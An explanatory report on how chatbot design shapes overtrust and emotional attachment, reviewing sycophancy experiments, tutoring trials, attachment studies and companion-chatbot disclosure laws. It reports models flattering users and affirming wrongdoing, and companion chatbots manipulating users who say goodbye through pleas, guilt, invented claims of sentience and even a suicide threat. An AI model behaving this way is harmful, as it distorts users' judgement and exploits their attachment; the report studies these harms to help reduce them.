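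A developer can have raters check the facts before they choose between replies, or add comparisons in which the better reply corrects the user. It can also ask the model the same question with different opinions attached, and penalise it if the answer changes with the opinion. As long as training also rewards approval, the preference for agreement works against these methods, so the developer has to test every new version. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it made the model too flattering.

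The tests should include users who are right. If every user in a test is mistaken, a model that contradicts everyone will pass, even though it is no more trustworthy than one that agrees with everyone.

### Experiments on flattering models

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when users described deception or illegal acts. In three experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a flattering model made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it.

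In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The models had to choose between two verdicts, so they could not give a balanced reply. They were current in 2025 and included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, so the percentages may not hold for their successors.

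For other messages, the researchers calculated how often a model endorsed the user's action, counting only replies that took a clear position. A developer that targeted only this measure could improve its score by training the model to avoid judgement, and a user with a bad plan would then get practical help with it instead of praise. Cheng and colleagues recognise that such help can amount to silent approval. They found the same pattern when they counted the replies in other ways.

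Two of the experiments tested how flattery affects people. In one, 804 participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict, and read a reply that either supported that person or did not. In the other, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were with the flattering version. The scales ran from 1 to 7, except for trust, which ran from 0 to 7.

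| Participants' rating | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the model's competence | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. Flattery is hard for a company to give up because, as the lower three rows show, people rated the flattering version more highly and wanted to use it again, even though it made their judgement worse.

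Ordinary training against flattery would probably have a smaller effect. In the study of people's own conflicts, the comparison chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The experiment thus compared flattery with criticism, and some of the difference in trust may reflect people's dislike of being criticised. The participants had also chosen ambiguous conflicts that no outsider had judged, so some who became surer of themselves may have been right. The experiment with imagined conflicts avoids this second problem, but its participants had less at stake. Both experiments measured what people said they would do after one session, not what they did.

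Participants called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the critical one, which is a serious problem for any safeguard that relies on users to notice flattery. The effects did not depend significantly on people's personality, age or attitude to AI, so a company could not solve the problem by protecting only a vulnerable group.

Making the chatbot sound less friendly would not be enough either. In the experiment with imagined conflicts, the researchers wrote each reply in two styles, one warm and one machine-like. Whether the reply took people's side affected how strongly they believed they were in the right, but its style made no difference.

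Training a chatbot to be warmer can still cause errors. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) retrained several models to sound warmer. The retrained models made more mistakes than the originals and were more likely to confirm a user's false belief, particularly if the user seemed sad. Cheng and colleagues varied only the tone of a reply, but training for warmth also changes the content. A company that makes its chatbot more comforting should therefore retest its accuracy on messages from distressed users as well as plain questions.

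### A tutor that gives hints

An accurate chatbot can also leave people worse off if they stop doing work they need to be able to do themselves. Schools are a good place to look for this because exams show what students can do without the chatbot.

Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran a trial in high school mathematics. Some students practised with an unrestricted assistant, some with a tutor designed to give hints instead of solutions, and some without AI. During practice, both AI groups did better than the group without AI, and the tutor group did best. In a later exam taken without AI, students who had used the unrestricted assistant did worse than those who had practised without AI, but the tutor largely prevented this loss.

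A teacher who looked only at the practice results would have concluded that both products were helping. Any workplace that judges a chatbot by how well people perform while using it could make the same mistake. The exam measured learning and did not directly measure overtrust, but the two are connected because people who have not learned a method are less able to notice when a chatbot gets it wrong.

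The tutor is a form of substitution. It helps with mathematics, as the assistant does, but changes what the chatbot produces without requiring students to switch anything on. A persistent student may still get a solution from the tutor if the only safeguard is a system prompt, but not if the software can release only hints that a teacher has written.

Students can also open an ordinary chatbot in another window, just as staff at the Texas hospital could still use the old needles. A trial in which students have only the tutor shows what it can achieve, but homework is a harder test because students can switch to the ordinary chatbot.

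### Making people answer first

Designers can slow people's acceptance of a chatbot's answers without changing the answers themselves. A chatbot might ask users for their answer before showing its own, make them wait, or show its advice only on request. Researchers call such designs cognitive forcing because they are meant to interrupt quick, automatic acceptance.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), which predates ChatGPT, introduced cognitive forcing to AI-assisted decisions. In its experiment, cognitive forcing reduced overreliance more than the usual approach of showing an explanation alongside the AI's recommendation. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. But participants gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A company that chose designs by satisfaction scores would therefore remove the most effective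 ones, just as one that followed the ratings in Cheng and colleagues' experiments would keep the flattery.

The hint-giving tutor applies a similar principle to language models, because students have to attempt the next step themselves. A chatbot that gives its full answer and then asks "Are you sure?" is a much weaker version, because the user has already seen an answer to agree with.

Cognitive forcing belongs between an engineering control and an administrative one. It works like an engineering control in that the software imposes the step on everyone, so nobody has to remember it or turn it on. But its benefit depends on what each person then does. Someone who has to give an answer first can type a random letter, and someone who has to wait ten seconds can look at their phone. The needle sheath that hospital staff had to push into place also needed an action each time, but that action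 was simple and was either done or not, whereas software cannot easily detect whether a person has thought about a question.

These designs can achieve only so much because they depend on users' effort. Claude Opus 5.5 gave 17 wrong answers per 100 difficult questions. If having to give their own answer first made half of users think properly, and those users caught 60% of the errors (both figures are invented), the number of errors that get through would fall by 30%, to about 12. Even if every user thought properly, about seven would get through. If the model instead guessed as rarely as Gemini 4 Carbon, and still answered as many questions correctly as it does now, the number would fall to about four without any effort from users.

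Cognitive forcing also interrupts people when the answer is right, which for Opus is about four times out of five on these questions and more often on easy ones. People who are interrupted needlessly all day are likely to find a way round the delay. With a well-calibrated model, designers can reserve the delay for answers that are both uncertain and important. But people would then see the model's most confident mistakes without a delay, so for decisions such as changing medication it may be better to delay every answer.

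### Whether greater accuracy creates overtrust

Improving a model's accuracy might lead people to trust it too much. People who rarely catch a chatbot making an error may stop checking its answers and be unprepared for the errors that remain.

The abstention figures show how this could happen. Suppose someone tests a chatbot by checking ten of its answers to difficult questions. If 21% of its answers are wrong, as with Opus, the chance that all ten will be right is only about 10%. If 4% are wrong, as with Argon, the chance is about 65%. Most people who tested Argon this way would find no mistakes and might conclude that it makes none.

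Whether the improvement then does more harm than good depends on how much less users check. Suppose they check right and wrong answers equally often, and checking always reveals a mistake. The share of cases in which they act on a wrong answer is then the share of answers that are wrong multiplied by the share they accept without checking. With 20% of answers wrong and 30% unchecked, this is 6%. If the developer halves the error rate to 10%, users are worse off only if they now leave more than 60% unchecked. If they were already leaving more than half unchecked, that share cannot double, so halving the error rate must help.

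The paradox is therefore most likely to affect people who used to check carefully, such as professionals. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) provides some direct evidence of this. Recruiters given a better AI assistant judged job applications less accurately than those given a worse one, because they put in less effort. However, *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) found that people's trust responded to the accuracy they observed as well as the accuracy they had been told about. Some decline in checking is also appropriate when a model improves, because it makes fewer errors.

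Charlotin's database of court cases grew in 2026 while the best models were guessing less often. This is consistent with the paradox but cannot establish it, because the growth may have other causes and many lawyers and litigants may have been using older or cheaper models.

The calculation also holds the number and importance of questions constant, although trust can increase both. Someone who has had good answers about recipes may start to ask about symptoms. If the error rate halves but a person asks three times as many questions of the same kind and checks the answers just as often, the number of wrong answers they act on rises by half. To find out whether a more accurate model has made its users safer, a developer has to measure what they do with it as well as how often it is wrong.

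## Design changes that reduce emotional attachment

Flattery may encourage emotional attachment as well as overtrust. It is one of several features that can make a chatbot feel like a companion, along with claims to have feelings, memory of earlier conversations, a human-sounding voice, unprompted messages and attempts to keep users talking when they say goodbye. A developer can change any of these without withdrawing the chatbot, but the evidence that they build attachment is much stronger for some than for others.

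| Feature | Best evidence | Support for an effect on attachment |
|---|---|---|
| Claims of feeling | A large randomised trial that varied them together with humour, personality and other friendly behaviour | Good for the combination, unknown for claims of feeling alone |
| Memory | The same trial, which switched memory on or off | Little sign of a large effect within four weeks |
| Voice | A randomised trial of voice and text | Mixed: slightly less dependence for the same time spent, but more time spent |
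| Praise | Interviews, and experiments in which flattery made people keener to return | Suggestive |
| Unprompted messages | Interviews | Weak |
| Resistance to goodbyes | An audit of apps, and experiments on how long people stay | Strong for time spent, untested for attachment |

The interviews in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* were with 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with chatbots as young adults, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chat histories. One woman came to trust her companion more after it told her that backing away from difficulties was "actually a very smart thing to do". Another got jealous phone notifications from her companion asking why she was with someone else. These accounts show how praise and unprompted messages can affect a person, but not how often they do, because the sample was only 16 volunteers, all of whom had been in romantic relationships with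 chatbots.

### Turning relationship-seeking behaviour up and down

The trial by Kirk and colleagues is the most informative because they could adjust a chatbot's friendliness as if with a dial. While a language model writes, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a steering vector, which is a direction in those numbers that separates replies seeking a relationship from replies avoiding one. If h is the model's internal state and v is the vector, the adjusted state is

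h + λv

where λ sets the dose. At λ = 0, the model (Llama-3.1-70B) behaves as usual. At +1 it is at its warmest and may claim to have lived through things, and at −1 it is cold and formal.

Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five chatbot settings. Participants talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomized whether each person would discuss emotional topics or British politics, and whether the chatbot could draw on earlier conversations.

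Participants rated their sadness when conversations ended on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who used relationship-seeking chatbots scored about 6 points higher than those who used relationship-avoiding ones, and the sadness grew over the month. Yet the relationship-seeking chatbots' lead in ratings of how engaging they were shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth.

In 23% of participants, sadness at parting grew while liking for the chatbot fell, which the researchers treat as a warning sign of dependence. They estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person showed this pattern. That implies rates of roughly 25% with relationship-seeking chatbots and 21% with relationship-avoiding ones, so most of the people affected would have shown the pattern with a relationship-avoiding chatbot too. For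 people who also discussed emotional topics, the estimate was one more for every 11.

Attachment peaked at λ = 0.5 and was lower at λ = 1, possibly because people found so much emotional display off-putting. If the developer of a companion app running at 1 halved the setting, users might become more attached. A developer that wants less attachment therefore has to go well below the peak, since a small reduction may not lower attachment.

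General-purpose chatbots, by contrast, are probably less warm than the setting that produced the most attachment. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score the replies of 100 models, and estimated that the median model released in 2025 was equivalent to a λ of 0.28. They also found that relationship-seeking behaviour had increased since 2023. Making a typical chatbot cooler should therefore reduce attachment, while making it warmer would bring it closer to the setting where attachment peaked.

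A sensible target may be near zero. At the end of the study, participants could say goodbye to their chatbot. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other settings. The trial tested only five settings, so the peak and the best target are approximate. It also used one vector to change humour, personality, simulated emotion and self-disclosure together, so developers cannot tell from the results which to remove first.

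Making a chatbot less warm may reduce its appeal to users less than a company's own tests suggest. Developers often train models on people's preferences in single conversations, when a relationship-seeking chatbot has its greatest advantage over a less warm one. A company that compared the two after a month of use would find a much smaller gap in preference.

Some outcomes depended more on the topic of conversation than on the chatbot's manner. Discussing emotional topics instead of politics raised reliance by 8.6 points, while a relationship-seeking manner raised it by 2.7. Reliance included wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions and acting on its advice. A company can change how its chatbot talks, but keeping people off emotional topics would mean refusing to help them.

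### Memory and persona

The chatbot's memory made no difference on most measures, though participants clearly noticed it. Memory moved their view of the chatbot from tool towards friend by 3 points, compared with 14 for relationship-seeking behaviour. Even without memory, the relationship-seeking versions seemed more personalised than the others. A rule that limits what a chatbot may remember, like New York's for minors, could therefore leave much of users' impression that the chatbot knows them.

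But four weeks of short conversations may be too short a time for memory to matter. One woman interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* said her companion sometimes mentioned a small detail from days or weeks earlier, which made her feel that it cared.

A plain persona may not prevent attachment either, at least among people who already have a companion. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 companion users talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, their perceptions of it began to converge with their perceptions of their own companions. The study did not include people without companions, who may respond differently. If people carry over habits from an existing companion, a plainer design will protect new users better than existing companion users.

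### Voice and time spent

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, tested whether a voice makes people more dependent on a chatbot. The researchers, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of mode (text, neutral voice or emotionally expressive voice) and conversation type (open-ended, a personal topic each day or an impersonal topic each day).

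For the same amount of time with the chatbot, people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than those who typed. The regression coefficients for dependence were −0.07 for the neutral voice and −0.11 for the expressive one. People given personal topics were slightly lonelier than those who chose their own, but less dependent.

People who spent longer with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier and more dependent on it (the coefficient for dependence was 0.10), and they socialised less. But the researchers did not assign people to spend more or less time, so this does not show that heavy use caused these outcomes. They adjusted for how lonely and dependent people were at the start, which rules out some other explanations, but not events during the month, such as a break-up that left someone both lonelier and keener to talk.

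The lack of random assignment also complicates the results for voice. People spent an average of 4.4 minutes a day typing, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the expressive one. Adjusting for time removed any effect the voices had through longer use. A company deciding whether to add a voice needs to know the voice's full effect, including that of the extra minutes.

Loneliness fell slightly on average, but the study had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain the drop.

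One study suggests that a chatbot could become more distant as a person uses it more, but its results are a reason for caution. Among heavier users, the neutral voice was associated with more problematic use and less socialising than text. The neutral voice also failed to offer support more often than the expressive one did. Making a chatbot more distant might therefore hurt the frequent users it is meant to protect.

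The choice of voice may also matter. The researchers randomly assigned each voice user a male-sounding or female-sounding voice. Users whose chatbot had a voice of the opposite gender to their own ended the month lonelier and more dependent, with coefficients of 0.17 and 0.16. This finding came from an exploratory analysis of many characteristics, so it needs to be replicated before a company uses it to choose a default voice.

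### Chatbots that resist goodbyes

Some companion apps try to keep users from leaving after they say goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) audited six apps by having GPT-4o play the user. In each of 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o said goodbye after four exchanges, and the researchers classified the app's reply.

In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used at least one manipulative tactic, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, used none, which shows that a companion can work without these tactics. The audit does not show whether the other companies designed the tactics or their models learned them from human dialogue.

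The researchers then tested five of the six tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or a manipulative one. They could then leave or keep chatting. In another, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time stayed afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
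|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Claims to need the user | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Presses for an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Refuses to let the user go | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The most effective reply was a hint that the companion had one more thing to say. It kept people about six times as long as a neutral goodbye did, and it did not make them significantly more likely to quit the app. Companies may stop using pleas and threats because they anger customers, but they don't have that reason to drop the hint.

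The researchers attributed the extra engagement to curiosity and anger, not to enjoyment or guilt. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters of participants said again that they wanted to leave. Many were polite about it, and some reassured the chatbot.

However, an extra minute of conversation doesn't amount to emotional dependence, and these participants had only just met the chatbot. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* describes longer relationships, including one in which a possessive AI companion threatened to kill itself when a woman tried to leave it. She knew it was not a real person, but the threat frightened her enough to put her off trying another AI relationship. Another user had created the character, so a company that checked only its own personas would have missed it.

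De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, suggests that two motives explain such cases. People seek comfort from those they are attached to, and they want to comfort anyone who seems distressed. When a companion simulates distress as its user leaves, leaving means both giving up a source of comfort and abandoning someone who appears to need help. De Freitas predicts that these tactics will work better on more attached users, but this is untested. The earlier experiment found no role for guilt, though 15 minutes of acquaintance may be too little for guilt to develop.

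### An engineering control for goodbyes

Removing these tactics is the clearest case of an engineering control for emotional dependence. The companion remains, as do its warmth and the user's bond with it, but the user's exposure falls because the conversation can end when the user decides to end it. This protects all users, including those unaware of the risk, because they don't have to read a warning, find a setting or resist a plea.

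Removing the pleas fits better with controls on exposure than with elimination, because the source of attachment remains. It could also count as elimination, since the chatbot no longer makes the pleas.

A company can enforce much of this change with ordinary code. De Freitas and colleagues used a list of 60 common expressions to find goodbyes in real conversations. Software could use a similar list to detect when a user says goodbye and send a human-written reply, instead of relying on the model to let the user go. The software would first have to check for signs of crisis, because a goodbye can hint at suicide, and a cheerful stock reply would then be dangerous.

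Removing the pleas would not cover every departure. In the three sets of conversations the researchers examined, between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations contained a goodbye, although the share exceeded half in some of the longest. People who leave without saying goodbye can still get a notification an hour later saying that their companion misses them. If a company removed the pleas but kept such notifications, it would only delay the pressure to return.

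### Training models on emotional reliance

Software can't catch most relationship-seeking behaviour at a single moment, so developers have to train models to avoid it. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025. The company worked with more than 170 mental health experts to train the model to recognise distress, respond with care and guide people towards real-world support. It reports that the update reduced replies that fell short of its desired behaviour by 65% to 80%.

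That range covers sensitive conversations in general, not only those about emotional reliance. It is also a relative reduction, so it does not show how many poor replies remain. An 80% reduction could mean a fall from 50% of replies to 10%, or from 5% to 1%.

OpenAI promised less "friend"-like behaviour in ChatGPT for Teens, which it announced in August 2026. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* tested more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch and rated the product an unacceptable risk for anyone under 18. Some protections worked, including refusing explicit sexual role-play, but others failed or got worse. Parents and regulators therefore need outside tests of such promises.

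OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents a public test that more than 80 licensed mental health experts helped develop. It covers everyday stress and difficult relationships, whereas most earlier tests focused on emergencies. Other companies can use it, which should make comparisons easier than when each developer sets its own standard.

All of these figures measure what models write, not whether users become less dependent, and the two can differ. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, raising λ from 0.5 to 1 made the chatbot's replies more relationship-seeking, but users became less attached. Grading only the replies would have wrongly ranked the λ = 1 version as the one more likely to create attachment.

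An outside filter could catch replies that training misses. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* had Claude judge 30 invented dialogues five times at every turn. When the filter required all five judgements to be positive, it blocked all ten dialogues with a parasocial bond and none of the 20 harmless ones. When one positive judgement was enough, it also blocked 12 of the harmless dialogues, mostly those in which the chatbot flattered the user. Claude also wrote the dialogues, so real conversations would probably be harder to judge. The method used about ten times as much computation as an ordinary chatbot.

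### Companions compared with word games

One randomised trial casts doubt on the idea that companion chatbots are unusually habit-forming. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle.

Four weeks after the trial, 40 of the 65 word-game players who answered a follow-up survey (62%) had kept playing for at least a while. Of the 65 Replika users, 14 (22%) had kept chatting, and six still were. During the trial, Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. More vulnerable participants did not report larger social effects than the others.

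This is good evidence that an ordinary person who tries a companion for three weeks will probably not get hooked. It is weaker evidence about dependence, because people can keep up a habit, such as a daily puzzle, without feeling distressed when they miss it or seeing less of their friends. The participants had also joined a paid study, and people who look for a companion themselves may want one more. Harm to a small minority could easily go undetected in groups of this size. If one user in 100 became dependent, there would be about a 52% chance that a group of 65 included no one affected.

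The trial weakens the case for treating every companion chatbot as addictive. But it compared whole products, so it cannot show whether Replika would have been more or less habit-forming without its memory, persona or replies to goodbyes.

### Benefits and the charge of paternalism

Many users value the features that a cautious developer might remove. One autistic man interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* had a chatbot companion that said it was autistic too and had had similar trouble with its family. These claims were false, but the man felt understood and thought the app was worth $40. A rule against chatbots inventing personal experiences would take away this comfort.

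Experiments have also found benefits, though mostly brief ones. In research that De Freitas reviews, talking to a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a stranger, and more than watching YouTube. The relief recurred over a week of daily use but did not build up. In another study in the review, texting with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot, although the people texting each other had met briefly beforehand.

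Removing the farewell tactics is hard to call paternalistic, because a person who says goodbye has already chosen to leave and the tactics work against that choice. Critics may have a stronger objection to making a chatbot less warm when adults have chosen it for its warmth. De Freitas similarly would keep constant availability, validation and empathy, but remove simulated distress, guilt appeals and pretended attempts to restrain the user. He may be too willing to keep validation, since a companion can acknowledge that someone is hurt without agreeing that they were right.

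The objection is stronger against reducing warmth for everyone, because most people who show signs of a strong bond come to no visible harm. In the donated conversations that Nguyen and colleagues studied, only 9.8% of users' messages contained any behaviour linked to emotional overreliance. They recommend that companies respond in graduated steps to patterns that recur and combine, rather than to single messages. That would leave the chatbot unchanged for most users, but it requires a company to monitor intimate conversations over months, which some adults may find more intrusive than a less warm chatbot.

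Letting users choose the tone would avoid that monitoring. Some major providers already offer both warm and businesslike personalities. A moderate default would protect people who never change it, and adults who wanted more warmth could still choose it. But those most at risk may be the first to select the warmest setting, and for them the safeguard would again depend on their own decision.

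## Disclosures, reminders and time limits

Labeling a chatbot as an AI does not make it any less warm, but US states have required labels more widely than any change to a chatbot's manner. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the companion-chatbot laws of twelve states. All twelve require a clear notice that the user is talking to an AI, and ten also require extra protection for minors. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

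A notice is easy to add, and an inspector can easily check for it, but whether it makes users safer depends on what they already know and what they do after reading it.

### What the laws require

The duty varies a good deal from place to place. New York's is in New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), and California's is in California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025). Washington's is in Washington State Legislature's *Regulating artificial intelligence companion chatbots* (2026) and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The last column below shows the number of notices each law would require in one unbroken conversation from 8 p.m. until just before midnight.

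| Law | Who must get a notice | When | Notices in the evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Every user of an AI companion | At the start (once a day is enough), then at least every three hours | 2 |
| California, adults | Users, if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot is human | No set interval | 0 or 1 |
| California, minors | Users the operator knows are minors | A disclosure, then a reminder at least every three hours, which also suggests a break | 2 |
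| Washington, adults | Every user of an AI companion | At the start, then at least every three hours | 2 |
| Washington, minors | Known minors, and users of chatbots directed to minors | At the start, then at least every hour | 4 |
| EU AI Act | Anyone who deals directly with an AI system, unless it is obviously one | By the first interaction | 0 or 1 |

California's disclosure rule for adults depends on whether they would mistake the chatbot for a human. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) says the law does not explain how to apply this test, and suggests that companies show the notice even if they think many customers don't need it. Oregon's law has a similar test, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). Such a test could exempt the products most likely to create attachment,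 since a person who signs up for an AI girlfriend already knows it is not human.

An earlier version of California's bill, analysed in an Assembly committee, would have required a notice to every user at the start and every three hours. It would also have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, a technique that keeps people coming back. The final law contains neither provision. It still requires a notice, though a different one, but not this change to the product.

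Since 2 August 2026, the European Union has required providers to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). Older systems had until 2 December to comply with separate rules on marking AI-generated content. The Commission's guidelines (2026) list AI companions among the systems covered but let providers choose the form of the notice, which must suit children if they are likely to use the system. A provider can skip the notice if it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person that the system is an AI. According to the law firm Covington, the guidelines say that a coding assistant sold only to professional developers may qualify for this exception, while a chatbot in an online helpdesk may not.

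### Whether users forget they are talking to software

These laws assume that the user doesn't know, or has lost sight of the fact, that the chatbot is software, and that a notice will correct this. They also assume that the user will then trust the chatbot less or feel less attached to it, and behave differently. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the EU rule is meant to help people avoid overreliance and adjust their trust. Washington's legislature was more concerned that chatbots might blur the line between human and artificial company for minors.

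Many attached users already know that their chatbot is not human, so a reminder has no false belief to correct. In an opinion paper summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo cite multiple studies in which people in relationships with chatbots knew this and still became strongly attached.

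People are more likely to be unaware that they are dealing with an AI when they have not chosen to use a chatbot. For example, a restaurant manager may not know that the messages booking a table come from an AI agent. The European Commission says that agents must disclose that they are artificial and whom they are acting for. This is new information for the manager and may well change what they agree to.

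Children may also mistake a chatbot for a person, although the best-known example is doubtful. *An Examination of Generative AI Response to Suicide Inquires* suggests that a 14-year-old who died after using Character.AI, apparently Sewell Setzer, may have come to believe that the chatbot was real. But Kevin Roose reported in the New York Times in 2024 that Setzer knew it was not a person, and that a message above every chat said the characters' words were made up. That disclosure was on the screen throughout, although a small line of text is weaker than the conspicuous notices that states now require.

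Some users accept that a companion is an AI but mistakenly believe that it is conscious and loves them, and these notices don't address that belief. JCOTS describes a 2026 study of more than 390,000 messages from 19 people who said that chatbots had caused them severe psychological harm. The chatbots' messages included claims to be sentient and to return the user's love. New York's notice has to state only that the user is not communicating with a human, which a user who believes the AI is conscious would already accept.

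Users also have to see the notice. Participants in the voice trial by Fang and colleagues spent about five minutes a day with ChatGPT, so they would never have seen a three-hour reminder. A heavy user can miss it too, by opening a companion app twelve times a day for 20 minutes each time. That adds up to four hours, but no conversation lasts long enough to trigger a reminder. Read literally, Washington's law would require twelve opening notices a day for this person, and New York's only one. People who see a notice twelve times a day will probably stop reading it.

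### The argument that reminders do harm

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders may harm some users, because telling an isolated person that their one source of support isn't human could make them feel more alone. The researchers connect this with what others have called a "bittersweet paradox", in which people take comfort from a chatbot but are saddened by knowing it isn't human.

A reminder could also strengthen the attachment it is meant to weaken. People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and so won't judge them or gossip, and confiding in a companion makes people feel closer to it. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* reports that human-like traits in counselling chatbots sometimes make people disclose less, which gives this some support. WUWM (2026) reports that the two researchers also worry that people may reveal intimate matters without the legal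 protection they would have with a doctor or lawyer.

Their gravest warning is that reminding vulnerable users that a companion does not exist in this world might encourage them to attempt suicide to join it in another. Campos-Castillo says that a young person who died by suicide expressed this wish in a final message. One message can't show that a reminder contributed to the death, but it is a reason not to send an automatic notice to someone in crisis.

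The evidence that reminders don't prevent attachment is better than the evidence that they cause harm. The first claim follows from studies of people who became attached even though they knew they were talking to a chatbot. The second is a prediction, and testing it would require randomly assigning users to get reminders or not. The two claims are also in tension, because a reminder that tells users nothing new might be expected to do little harm as well as little good. Both can be true only if being reminded at a particular moment matters more than knowing in general. That is plausible, since a widow who knows her husband is dead can still be hurt by a letter addressed to him.

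Supporters of disclosure can reply that the laws have to protect confused users too, and that a company can't reliably tell which users are confused. Washington's legislature also gave transparency and users' dignity as aims in their own right. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think reminders may be useful in some contexts, and they call for research on when to send and pause them, not for abolishing them.

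Fixed intervals make such a pause difficult. The laws of New York and Washington require a notice at least every three hours, and neither has an exception for a user who is talking about suicide when it is due. Both states let companies choose the wording. A company could add a crisis line to the notice, or send it a little early, before the conversation becomes more distressing. A legislature could do more by allowing a company to delay the notice while its suicide protocol is active.

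### Trials of accuracy warnings

Companies also put labels on chatbots to reduce overtrust, usually a permanent notice that the chatbot can make mistakes. A post on Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, questions whether such a notice is a sufficient warning and expresses doubt that even better interventions would overcome people's tendency to treat chatbots as human.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports a randomised trial that compared a disclaimer with two more elaborate designs among 400 Americans recruited online. Each participant answered two hard logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question alone, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The researchers chose advice that was wrong about half the time and paid small bonuses for correct answers.

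Participants saw one of four versions of the advice:

- plain advice with an explanation
- the same advice with a reminder to verify it, because the chatbot might not know the user's circumstances
- advice with words highlighted in red or pink where the model had been unsure which word to write
- advice that argued for an answer without stating it, so that participants had to work it out

Bo and colleagues counted only cases in which the advice differed from the participant's first answer. Following bad advice was overreliance, and rejecting good advice was underreliance. The first two columns of figures below show what participants did on the logic questions. The last two are a calculation from them. If the chatbot is right in a share q of disagreements, and people follow a share g of its good advice and b of its bad advice, their share of correct decisions is

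q × g + (1 − q) × (1 − b)

| Version | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | Correct decisions if q = 50% | Correct decisions if q = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 55% | 64% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 64% | 70% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 57% | 53% |
| Unstated answer | 58% | 37% | 61% | 59% |

People who saw plain advice knew it came from an AI and still followed more than half of the bad advice. So disclosure alone did not lead them to the cautious trust the European Commission hopes for.

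Highlighting and leaving the answer unstated both significantly reduced overreliance. People also followed less of the good advice, though those drops could have been due to chance. A warning that helps users of an unreliable chatbot can therefore lead to worse decisions when the chatbot is reliable. If the same rates applied to a chatbot that was right in 90% of disagreements, highlighting would reduce correct decisions from 64% to 53%. It would help only if the chatbot were right in fewer than about 56% of disagreements.

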